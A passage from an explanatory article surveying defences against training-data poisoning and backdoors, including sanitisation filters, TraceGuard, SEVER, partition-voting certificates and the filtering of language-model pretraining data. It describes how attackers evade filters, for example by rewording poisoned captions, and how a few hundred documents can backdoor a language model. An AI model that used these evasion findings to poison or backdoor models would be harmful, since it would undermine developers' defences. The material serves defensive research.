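The failures looked much closer to independent in a small test on malware, where the attacker had not adapted to the combination. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, altered malicious files so that a defender might add them to the training data as harmless. One detector examined each file's byte statistics, another its text and libraries, and a third its structure. They caught 25.0%, 18.4% and 94.2% of the poison respectively, and together they caught 95.6%. If their failures had been independent, together they would have caught 96.5%.

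Nearly all of that came from the structural detector. The other two added 1.4 percentage points, and the combination discarded 15.5% of clean data. In a separate test, the structural detector alone mislabelled 5.7% of files.

The 95.6% also refers to the most heavily altered files, which did little harm. They reduced the share of malware recognised by the final detector from 94.7% to 93.1%, while the most lightly altered files reduced it to 86.0%. Dolejš and colleagues call the test preliminary. It used 12,500 files, and the attacker tried to fool a substitute for the final detector, rather than the three filters.

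### Voting between time slices

In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues described an early sanitisation filter that relied on a vote. They had outlined the method the year before in a workshop paper, *Data Sanitization*. They wanted to train detectors of malicious network traffic on recordings that might contain attacks. They assumed that any particular attack would appear only briefly, so most short stretches of a long recording would be free of it.

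They split 300 hours of traffic into slices of three hours and trained a small model of normal traffic, a *micro-model*, on each. All the micro-models then judged every packet in the next 100 hours. If $L_i$ is 1 when micro-model $i$ calls a packet abnormal and 0 otherwise, the packet's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ are either all equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. The defender removes packets whose score exceeds a threshold $V$ and trains one final detector on the rest. (Other defences keep the separate models and let them vote on each new input.)

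Suppose there are 100 micro-models with equal weights and the threshold $V$ is 0.35. If an attack appears in ten slices, ten micro-models learn to treat it as normal, but the other 90 still flag it, so the defender removes it. If it appears in 65 slices, only 35 micro-models flag it and the attack stays in the data. The vote works only if the share of poisoned slices is below $1 - V$. Lowering $V$ lets the vote tolerate more poisoned slices but also discards more harmless traffic that is rare.

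The method worked well when attacks were brief. On three web servers, one type of detector caught none of the test attacks without sanitisation and all of them with it, while its false alarm rate stayed below 0.4%. Sanitisation also raised another type's detection rate to between 61% and 87%.

Cretu and colleagues then put the same attack packet into every slice and into the data they wanted to clean. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. Every micro-model had learned to treat the packet as normal, so the vote had no majority of unpoisoned models. Using more slices would not help if the attack appeared in those as well. An attacker could do this by sending the packet once every three hours, which adds very little to the total traffic.

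Their remedy was to have each server also model the traffic it had rejected and share that model with the others. When one server's data contained a persistent attack that the other two had filtered out, removing everything that matched those two servers' models restored detection to 100%. The quickest method roughly doubled the false alarm rate, because traffic that is abnormal on one server can be normal on another. A slower one avoided the extra false alarms but took 11 to 33 minutes instead of under half a minute. Both methods fail if the attacker poisons all the servers, and a malicious participant could share a model that makes the others discard legitimate traffic.

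How the defender divides the data also matters. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) uses micro-models to find wrong labels in fraud data, but shuffles the data before slicing it. Shuffling is reasonable if the errors are already scattered, but it would help an attacker whose poison all arrives at once. If 100 poisoned examples arrive within three hours, they would affect one or two time slices without shuffling, and about 63 of 100 slices with it.

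### TraceGuard's idea: poison has to pull together

The micro-models all check different data for the same thing, whereas TraceGuard (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks the same data for different things. It is designed for datasets of images with accompanying text, works before training, and can be used without knowing the type of attack or the amount of poison.

A single poisoned example can look normal, but the attacker needs a small set of them to change the model despite a much larger clean dataset. The poisoned examples therefore have to push the model in a similar direction, so they usually share a pattern, such as a trigger or a false association between two concepts.

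Let $J$ measure how strongly the model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the combined dataset. The poison then changes $J$ by

$$\Delta J = R + \varepsilon \sum_{z \in Z} I(z)$$

Here $Z$ is the set of shared patterns. The influence $I(z)$ is the fraction of poisoned examples that carry pattern $z$, multiplied by their average push towards the attacker's goal. The remainder $R$ covers everything the sum leaves out, including interactions between examples. If the attack needs an increase of at least $\kappa$ and $R$ is smaller than that, at least one pattern must satisfy

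$$I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\varepsilon |Z|}$$

An attacker who halves the amount of poison therefore needs each pattern to have twice the influence. Spreading the poison over more patterns reduces the influence each one needs.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that $R$ is small, but Hu and colleagues showed that the combined effect of similar points can greatly exceed the sum of their separate effects. Second, it shows only that the influence must exist, and a defender who has not trained the model cannot measure it directly. Li and colleagues accept that experiments must settle whether their features reveal it.

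### Six features

TraceGuard uses two existing networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which convert images and texts into lists of numbers so that similar items lie close together. From these it computes six features for every example:

| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Average similarity between the example's text and the texts of the 10 most similar images | Low |
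| Text-to-image support | Average similarity between the example's image and the images of the 10 most similar texts | Low |
| Neighbour disagreement | Whether moving to similar images and then to similar texts leads to different examples from moving in the reverse order | High |
| Support gap | How much more similar the neighbours are in the medium used to find them than in the other | High |
| Phrase frequency | Share of the dataset that contains the example's most common short phrase | High |
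| Erasure gain | Largest rise in image-to-text support after deleting one phrase | High |

Suppose an attacker captions an image of a dog as a banana. The most similar images are of other dogs, whose captions don't mention bananas, so image-to-text support is low. If the attacker instead adds the same odd phrase to hundreds of accurate captions, each caption still fits its image fairly well. But the phrase becomes unusually frequent, and deleting it from a caption makes that caption more similar to the captions of the most similar images.

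No single feature found most of the poison in every attack. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean examples, neighbour disagreement found 90% of the poison in Shadowcast, an attack that makes a model mistake one concept for another. It found only 9% in the Text-Guided Backdoor, which uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger. Phrase frequency found 2% of the poison in Shadowcast and 100% in the Text-Guided Backdoor. In a third attack, BadCLIP, the best feature found only 28%.

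### How it combines them and decides how much to remove

Combining six features by averaging each example's ranks can hide strong evidence from a single feature. A poisoned example at the 99th percentile on one feature and the 50th on the other five averages about 58, so it ranks below a clean example at the 65th on all six.

TraceGuard instead keeps five rankings. One combines the two kinds of support, and another uses neighbour disagreement alone. Two more pair erasure gain with phrase frequency and with the support gap, taking the higher percentile of each pair. The last uses each example's highest percentile on any feature. The agreement count $a_i$ is the number of rankings that put example $i$ in their top 10%:

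$$a_i = \sum_{v=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\{r_v(i) \ge 0.9\}$$

where $r_v(i)$ is the example's percentile in ranking $v$. These are not five independent votes. An example with an extreme erasure gain can score 3 from that measurement alone, because three of the rankings use it.

TraceGuard then chooses the ranking whose top examples have the most support from the others and decides how far down it to cut. For each candidate share $p$ from 1% to 70%, it computes the contrast $c$, the average count above the cut minus the average below it. Among shares with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one that maximises $p(c - 2)$. The following invented case shows how this works:

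| Share above the cut | Average count above | Average count below | Contrast | $p(c-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 0.17 | 3.33 | 0.133 |
| 15% | 2.6 | 0.13 | 2.47 | 0.071 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.000 |

It would choose 10%. A cut at 5% has a higher contrast, but leaves out many examples that several rankings also consider suspicious.

This gives a first set of suspects, which TraceGuard then tries to improve. It looks for phrases that are common among the suspects but rare in the whole dataset, and builds a new set from every example that contains one. This can add poison from below the cut and drop clean examples from above it. If no phrases qualify, it looks for a small group of examples at the top of a ranking, with feature values far more extreme than those just below. It removes whichever new set has the highest contrast, or the first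 set if no new one qualifies. Against one attack, MP-Nav, these steps raised the share of poison removed from 5% to 100% and cut the share of clean data removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

### What it removed

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next-best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. After models were trained on the filtered data, attack success (or the equivalent measure for that attack) was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17.

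Li and colleagues also tested simpler ways of using the same features. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, after one training run for each. The averaged ranking removed as many examples as TraceGuard did.

| Attack | No filter | Fixed 5% removal | Averaged ranking | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 31.1 | 58.9 | 23.9 | 0.9 |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 68.3 | 68.5 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
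| BadCLIP++ | 91.4 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 3.2 |
| MP-Nav | 94.3 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 0.7 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |

Both methods removed the same number of examples, so the difference between the last two columns must come from which examples each method chose. Diverse measurements helped little here until the defender combined them in a way that let one strong signal count.

### Where it failed

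An attacker who knew TraceGuard could sometimes evade it. Li and colleagues gave the attacker several alternative wordings for the poisoned text, so that no phrase recurred too often, and in some tests also let the attacker alter the images. The results, in per cent, are averages over three training runs:

| Attack | Success without filter | Poison removed | Success after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
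| BadCLIP++, original | 87.4 | 100 | 4.2 |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings | 87.3 | 100 | 9.0 |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings and altered images | 8.1 | 1.0 | 10.2 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 26.5 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 33.9 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, eight wordings | 11.5 | 29.3 | 28.8 |

BadCLIP++ supports the idea behind TraceGuard, because the changes that hid the poison also ruined the attack. The Text-Guided Backdoor contradicts it, because two wordings were enough to hide most of the poison without weakening the attack. Its exact figures are uncertain because results varied widely between runs (the 33.9% has a standard deviation of 18.9 points). However, the drop in the share of poison removed doesn't depend on training.

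Removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in ToxicTextCLIP, a text-based attack, yet attack success rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard found left attack success at 79.0%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%. Two other filters each removed about 94% of this poison, but one cut attack success by 46 points and the other made no difference.

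Changing the amount of poison caused other failures. When Li and colleagues drew new datasets with different shares of BadCLIP++ poison, TraceGuard found none of it at any of the four rates tested between 0% and 5%, although it removed 10% of each dataset. Low rates alone can't explain this, because TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison in the main test, where it made up only about 0.3% of the data. With the Concept-Guided Backdoor, TraceGuard found all the poison when it made up 10% of the data, but only 3.4% of the poison when it made up 20%.

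TraceGuard also removed data when there was no poison. It discarded 5% to 10% of the examples in clean datasets from a single source, and 20% of those in a clean dataset that mixed several sources. The mixed dataset lost 41% of the examples from one source and only 6% from another. This is partly because TraceGuard always removes something. If no cut gives enough contrast, it still takes the top 1% as its first set of suspects. A defender who uses it routinely would lose clean examples from every unpoisoned dataset and could lose much of an unusual source.

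Several attacks at once also caused trouble. Li and colleagues put 600 poisoned examples into datasets of 100,000:

- With two attacks, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the poison from a simple patch backdoor, which it had found completely when that was the only attack.
- With four attacks, it found at least 90% of the poison from each of three, including the patch backdoor, but less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison.

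TraceGuard chooses one final set of suspects instead of merging the candidate sets, so one attack can make it miss another, much as decoys do. Merging the sets might catch both attacks but would discard more clean data. BaDLoss, a defence designed for several attacks at once, discards 40% of the dataset.

TraceGuard's results also depended on the choice of encoder. With one alternative image and text encoder, it found 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison instead of 100%. With another, it found none of the poison from a different attack, although it had removed almost all of that poison before. Five of the six features depend on the encoders, so a poor choice can weaken all five at once.

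### When does diversity help?

Filters are most likely to fail independently if they rely on information that the attacker can't control all at once. Cretu and colleagues gained nothing from many micro-models when all had seen the same attack, but two servers with clean data were enough to expose it. Records of who supplied each example could help in the same way. Running TraceGuard with several encoders would remove its dependence on one pair, but an attacker could optimise against all of them, and each encoder would add its own mistakes on clean data.

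Using different kinds of filter also helps if evading one makes it harder to evade another or weakens the attack. A defender can check this only with an attack designed to evade all of them at once. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, suggest adding a new detector for each new kind of attack. This extends protection to attacks already identified, but it doesn't force the next attacker to accept a weaker attack or a higher risk of being caught by another filter.

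Before adding a filter, the defender can compare the poison that only the new filter catches with the clean data that only it discards. In the malware test, two extra detectors caught another 1.4% of the poison and probably discarded around a tenth of the clean data. That could be worthwhile if the last few poisoned files were enough to keep the attack working, as the last few poisoned examples were with ToxicTextCLIP. Otherwise, the defender might do better to make the best single filter stricter.

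## Can harm be limited when the poison cannot be found?

A defender can limit what poison does to a model without knowing which points are poisoned. In robust estimation, the defender removes points only when the data vary more than expected in some direction, and tolerates poison that barely moves the average. In partition voting, the defender trains many models on separate parts of the data, so each poisoned point can change at most one vote. Both methods have proofs that hold no matter how the poisoned points hide one another. But robust estimation needs well-behaved clean data, and partition voting guarantees protection only against small amounts of poison.

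### Why moving an average leaves a trace

Suppose the clean data have mean 0 and variance σ² in some direction, and the attacker places a fraction ε of the combined data at distance $a$. The mean moves to $\varepsilon a$, and the variance around it becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2a^2) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2a^2 = (1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)a^2$$

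The shift in the mean is proportional to $a$, but the added variance is proportional to $a^2$. With 3% poison:

| Distance of the poison | Shift in the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7σ | 0.05σ | 1.05σ² |
| 3σ | 0.09σ | 1.23σ² |
| 5σ | 0.15σ | 1.70σ² |
| 10σ | 0.30σ | 3.88σ² |

An attacker who moves the mean by 0.3σ nearly quadruples the variance, which is easy to notice. A shift of 0.05σ raises it by only 5%, which could be chance. Using less poison makes a given shift easier to notice, because each poisoned point has to lie further out. With 1% poison, a shift of 0.3σ raises the variance to 9.9σ².

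In one dimension, a simple distance test would also catch points at 10σ. The variance becomes useful when there are many features. With 2,500 independent features of variance 1, a typical clean example lies 50 from the mean, so an L2 filter can't reject poison at that distance. If 300 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and all lie 50 out in the same direction, they move the mean by 1.5 and raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 74. If the attacker scatters them in random directions instead, no direction has unusually high variance, but their effects on the mean mostly cancel, moving it by only about 0.09.

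Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, conclude that the defender needs to find only the outliers that together shift the estimate enough to matter.

### A filter with a stopping rule

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, turn this idea into a filter. The defender

1. finds the direction in which the data vary most;
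2. stops and accepts the current mean if the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data would produce;
3. otherwise removes the points that lie furthest out in that direction, and starts again.

Spectral Signatures scores images in the same way but lacks the stopping rule, which a defender needs when filtering repeatedly to get past decoys.

The filter can't avoid removing some clean points, but it can remove more poison than clean data on average. One version scores each point by its squared distance from the mean in the chosen direction. It then picks a random cut-off between zero and the highest score and removes every point that scores above it, so a point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. If there are 9,700 clean points and the attacker puts 300 at 10σ, the filter removes all 300 and about 112 clean points on average.

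If the attacker puts the 300 points at 1.7σ instead, the variance is close to normal and the filter stops at once. Its poison recall is zero, but it still limits the harm, because the mean is off by only 0.05σ.

The proven limit on the error doesn't grow with the number of features. If the clean data have variance 1 in every direction and extreme values are as rare as in a bell curve, the error is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction of the data. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the limit is a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.17 at 3% poison. Taking the median of each feature separately, or using the kind of central point that ANTIDOTE uses, can give an error proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of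 features.

No method can reduce the error to zero, even with unlimited data. Diakonikolas and Kane explain this with two clean populations whose means differ slightly. The attacker can add different poison to each so that the combined data look identical, and the defender then can't tell which mean is right.

### What the clean data have to look like

The proofs require clean data whose mean and variance hardly change in any direction when any small share of the points is removed. They also require many examples, and for the stricter limit the number must grow in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 2.8 million for 2,500 features and 3% poison. With only 10,000 examples, chance alone would make the variance of clean data appear more than twice its true value in some direction, and an attacker can exploit that difference.

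Small groups in the clean data can violate the first requirement. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Plotting the two main directions of variation in this data normally produces a rough map of Europe, but the noise they added destroyed it. The filter recovered most of the map, but it also removed data from real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset included only four people from Turkey, so their data looked much like noise.

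The filter's theoretical settings were also so cautious that a direct implementation of the original algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases. The researchers therefore adjusted the cut-off until the filter removed roughly as many points as they believed were corrupted, a number that a real defender would have to guess.

### Applying the idea to a trained model

Accurate averages do not guarantee a good model, as the IMDB reviews showed. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies robust estimation to the average gradient. Training brings this average to zero, and poison has to shift it to alter the model.

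SEVER first trains a model on all the data. It then computes every example's gradient, subtracts the average and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It removes the examples whose gradients lie furthest out in that direction and retrains the model. SPECTRE applies a related robust estimator to a network's representations of images rather than to gradients.

The guarantee requires a limit σ² on the variance of the clean gradients in every direction. With at least 90% probability, SEVER then returns a model at which the size of the average gradient on clean data is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the data. For convex losses, such as those of linear classifiers, this means the model's average loss is close to the lowest possible. For a neural network, it means only that training on clean data would almost have stopped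 there, and the model may still be a bad one. Because the bound depends on the square root of ε, reducing the poison from 4% to 1% only halves it.

SEVER's tests on Enron emails used the attack method of Koh and colleagues. With 1% poison, SEVER held the error to 7.3% in the worst case, while the alternatives, including filters based on distance and loss, allowed between 13.4% and 20.5%. With 3% poison, SEVER's error was at most 7% on 42 of 48 variants of the attack, but reached 13.5% on one of the others.

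Masking caused those six failures. The first model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly and by a wide margin, so their gradients were zero and SEVER did not remove them. After SEVER removed other poisoned emails, the retrained model misclassified these and their scores rose. Filtering for three rounds instead of two reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six cases.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also predicted the activity of drug molecules, with poison equal to 10% of the clean data. SEVER's squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.23 without poison and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the alternatives. Most of the other filters did worse than using no filter, because they removed mainly clean data.

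These results are encouraging but don't show that the guarantee holds in practice. The experiments replaced the stopping rule with a fixed number of rounds, and used the true amount of poison to decide how many examples to remove. The theory for linear classifiers needs a number of examples proportional to at least $d/\varepsilon$. With Enron's 5,116 word counts ($d$) and 3% poison ($\varepsilon$), $d/\varepsilon$ is about 170,000, but the dataset has only 4,137 emails. The researchers looked for the attack variants that were most effective against SEVER, but only among attacks built to get past other filters. An attack built to get past SEVER might do more damage.

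The guarantee also covers only average loss on clean data, so a model could satisfy it and still misclassify every image that carries a trigger.

### One point, one vote

Partition voting protects individual answers instead of the average. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into $k$ parts that don't overlap and train a separate model on each. All the models then classify each new input, and the class with the most votes wins. (The micro-models of Cretu and colleagues voted only on which training data to remove.)

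The method (DPA for short) has to ensure that an added point affects only one model, so it assigns each example to a part using a number computed from that example alone. For images, this number is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by $k$. DPA also sorts the examples within each part and fixes the random choices made in training, so that the same part always produces the same model.

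If $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the number of insertions or deletions that provably cannot change the answer is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

This number is the *certificate* for that input. Each poisoned point can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the gap by two. The term $\mathbf{1}[c' < c]$ covers ties, which go to the class with the lower number.

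Suppose 250 models classify a photograph. The vote is 160 for "cat" and 60 for "dog", with the other 30 spread over several classes. If an attacker inserts 49 points, the worst possible result is 111 to 109, so the answer is still "cat". A fiftieth point could produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so up to 24 alterations cannot change the answer.

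The proof assumes that a single poisoned point gives the attacker complete control of a model. It therefore holds wherever the 49 points lie, however normal they look and however well they mask one another. Even a thousand tightly clustered points can change only one vote if they all land in the same part.

The defender doesn't need clean data to compute the certificate. If the data contain 49 or fewer poisoned points, deleting them would not change the models' answer, so that answer is the one clean data would have produced.

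The guarantee fails if a quantity computed from the whole dataset influences every model. Levine and Feizi therefore had to correct existing training code that adjusted the brightness of images using constants from the full training set. A sanitisation filter can cause the same problem if it runs on all the data before the split, because a few poisoned points can change which clean examples it discards from every part. A defender who wants both the filter and the guarantee has to filter each part separately.

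*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (November 2026) addresses a related difficulty in networks of connected items, where examples aren't independent. The paper assigns each connection to a part according to the features of the two items it joins, so an attacker who changes one connection or label affects only one part.

### How much poison the certificates cover

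A certificate cannot exceed half the number of models, so large certificates require many models. But as the number of models grows, each one learns from less data and makes more mistakes. The last column of the table shows how many examples an attacker can insert or delete with half the test images still certain to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
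|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The method works well on digits because they are easy to learn from a few examples. The 509 images are 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the nine images are only 0.018%, and the method still loses a lot of accuracy. Ordinary networks classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about 20 points more than the vote of 50 models.

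Training time is a smaller problem because each model sees so little data. Training all 250 models for CIFAR-10 took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. But the defender must run every model on each new input.

The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from all the images without their labels, and each model needs its own part of the data only for the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version classified 89.0% of images correctly, and its predictions for half of the images withstood 392 changed labels. So most of the lost accuracy comes from learning what images look like from too few examples. This version fails if the attacker can add images. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) is about certificates that give the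 exact number of labels an attacker must change, whereas earlier ones give only a lower limit.

### Getting more protection from the same data

DPA's certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that every poisoned point reaches a model that was voting for the winning class. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reduces this pessimism by using each example several times. It divides the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to $d$ of $kd$ models. Each model still trains on as much data as in DPA, and each example still affects the same share of the votes. But some of the $d$ models an example reaches were probably voting for the wrong class already, so the attacker gains nothing from controlling them.

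*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses votes that DPA wastes. In the photograph example, 30 models voted for neither "cat" nor "dog". In a second round, every model votes for whichever of the two it rates as more likely. If 20 of the 30 vote for "cat", the result is 180 to 70, and the attacker needs about 55 points to reverse it instead of 50. The attacker might also change which two classes reach the second round, so the certificate has to be based on whichever route takes the fewest points.

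The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each of these methods is guaranteed to classify correctly after 10 or 20 insertions or deletions, with $k = 50$.

| Method | Networks trained | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with a run-off | 1,600 | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| DPA with 32 networks per part and a run-off | 1,600 | 61.5% | 47.6% |

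In the last row, 32 networks with different random starting values are trained on each part of the data and cast one combined vote. Most of the gain comes from this averaging, since the run-off never added more than 3.7 points to it on CIFAR-10. The gain is also uneven. With 16 networks per part instead of 32, the last figure falls from 47.6% to 27.5%. A run-off without averaging trains much faster, taking about 3 hours with $k = 250$, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$.

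Even the best result here concerns only 20 changes to 50,000 images, or 0.04%. Voting schemes may not get much better. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), DPA and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

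Real attacks may do less harm than the proofs allow for. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) describes a test of DPA in which fewer than 1% of the targeted cases were misclassified when at most 15% of the data was poisoned, and 28% when 40% was poisoned. Using more partitions again reduced targeted errors but lowered accuracy.

### Certificates for language models

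Partition voting suits pretrained language models because they can learn a new task from few examples. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each part. For the median test case, an attacker has to poison at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to make the vote choose a different tool. The highest possible figure with 500 models is 250. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

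Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require enough hardware to run them all at once. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Longer text is harder to protect, because changing one word changes the context for every later word. Using 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers, Ghitu and Wicker could certify that one poisoned example would not change the first six or so tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply, on average. With nine poisoned examples, the average was half a token or less. A run-off raised the averages to about eight tokens with one poisoned example and about one token with nine.

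A defender may care only about preventing a particular harmful answer, which is easier to guarantee. Suppose the attacker in the vote of 160 to 60 wants an answer that has no votes yet. They have to take about 80 votes from the leader, compared with about 50 to make the runner-up win. In the tests with 20 models, three poisoned examples could almost never force a reply to begin in the same way as a specified unsafe one. With nine poisoned examples, the guarantee held for 26% to 55% of prompts.

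Voting also helped in a test where the certificates no longer applied. An attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 models. In the worst case, attack success was 48.9% for a single model and 5.7% for the vote. This is probably because the attack succeeded on fewer than half the prompts for each model, so it rarely succeeded on a majority of models for the same prompt. If so, voting would offer little protection against an attack that works reliably on each model.

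All these certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. The 500 models start from the same pretrained network, so poison in its pretraining data could affect every vote. This gap matters because as few as 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining.

### Does protecting each answer prevent a backdoor?

DPA's certificate also applies to inputs that carry a trigger. Suppose the 250 models, if trained on clean data, would vote 160 to 60 for "cat" over "dog" when shown a cat with a yellow square. Then 49 poisoned points can't change the answer to "dog". But *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection helps only if the trigger doesn't fool a cleanly trained model. If the yellow square covers the cat's face, for example, even models trained on clean data might get it wrong.

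The main difficulty is that an attack can use far more poison than DPA withstands. Qi and colleagues used 150 payload samples on CIFAR-10, while DPA withstands nine changes for half of the test images. If the training set were split into 50 parts of 1,000 images, each part would contain about three of those samples. Every model would then train on the same proportion of payload samples as an undefended one, 0.3%, and each might learn the backdoor. Fewer examples per model might make the backdoor harder to learn, but the proof doesn't cover that.

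A certificate could even be misleading here. If all 50 models have learned the trigger, they might vote unanimously that the cat is a dog, and the formula would give that answer the highest possible certificate, 24 or 25. The certificate would be correct, since no 24 insertions or deletions would change the answer, but the data already contains 150 poisoned samples, so the answer can still be wrong. To rely on a certificate, the defender needs some other reason to believe that the number of poisoned examples is below the certified number, such as a limit on how many examples each contributor can supply.

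Researchers are also developing guarantees that don't depend on voting alone. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) shows how to certify the training process itself, which developers might combine with voting. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers attackers who change both the training data and the test input, as backdoor attackers do. It combines techniques such as training on random subsets and adding random noise. It tests them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are much easier to protect than the data of a large language model.

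Partition voting also leaves all the poison in the dataset. If another developer trains a single ordinary model on the same data, the certificates do not apply to that model.

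## Can filters clean the training data of language models?

Filters can make a language model harder to poison, but the filters that developers have published mainly check whether a text is well formed, and poisoned text can be well formed too. A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model trained on many millions. Another attack, Phantom Transfer, spreads a weak influence over so many texts that no single one looks suspicious.

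### Why text is harder to filter

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a huge corpus, mostly collected from the web, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. Pretraining text has no class labels, so a filter can't measure how far a document lies from the average of its class. TraceGuard, the filter of Li and colleagues, compares images with their captions, but most web pages have no separate description to check them against.

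The published pipelines instead use rules about length, repetition and symbols, identify the language, remove near-duplicates, and often score quality with a small classifier. Some newer filters use a language model to judge each text. All these steps except removing near-duplicates examine one text at a time.

Filtering pipelines discard most of the text they receive. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reproduced the filters behind RefinedWeb, a large web dataset, and only 13% of the text was left. But these filters are designed to remove low-quality text, so poisoned text survives if it resembles good text.

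### What gets through

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated malicious comments on web pages to estimate how often they would end up in a training set. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 72% of the simulated comments, and the filters used for the open dataset Dolma 3 then kept 5.5% of the pages that still contained one. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance per page. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

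The filters removed most of the poison because they remove most pages. The poison survived 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with ordinary comments.

Poisoned computer code passes through filters more easily. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined code from Poison Fountain, which feeds faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. They found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples. A public pipeline for cleaning code still kept 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of real code. They also tested text from a program that traps crawlers in endless generated pages. A trivial punctuation change raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

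Zhang and colleagues have already found 564 documents from three such services in Common Crawl, and one page in FineWeb, a dataset developers use for pretraining. These documents don't all teach the same hidden behaviour, so their presence doesn't mean that any model has a backdoor.

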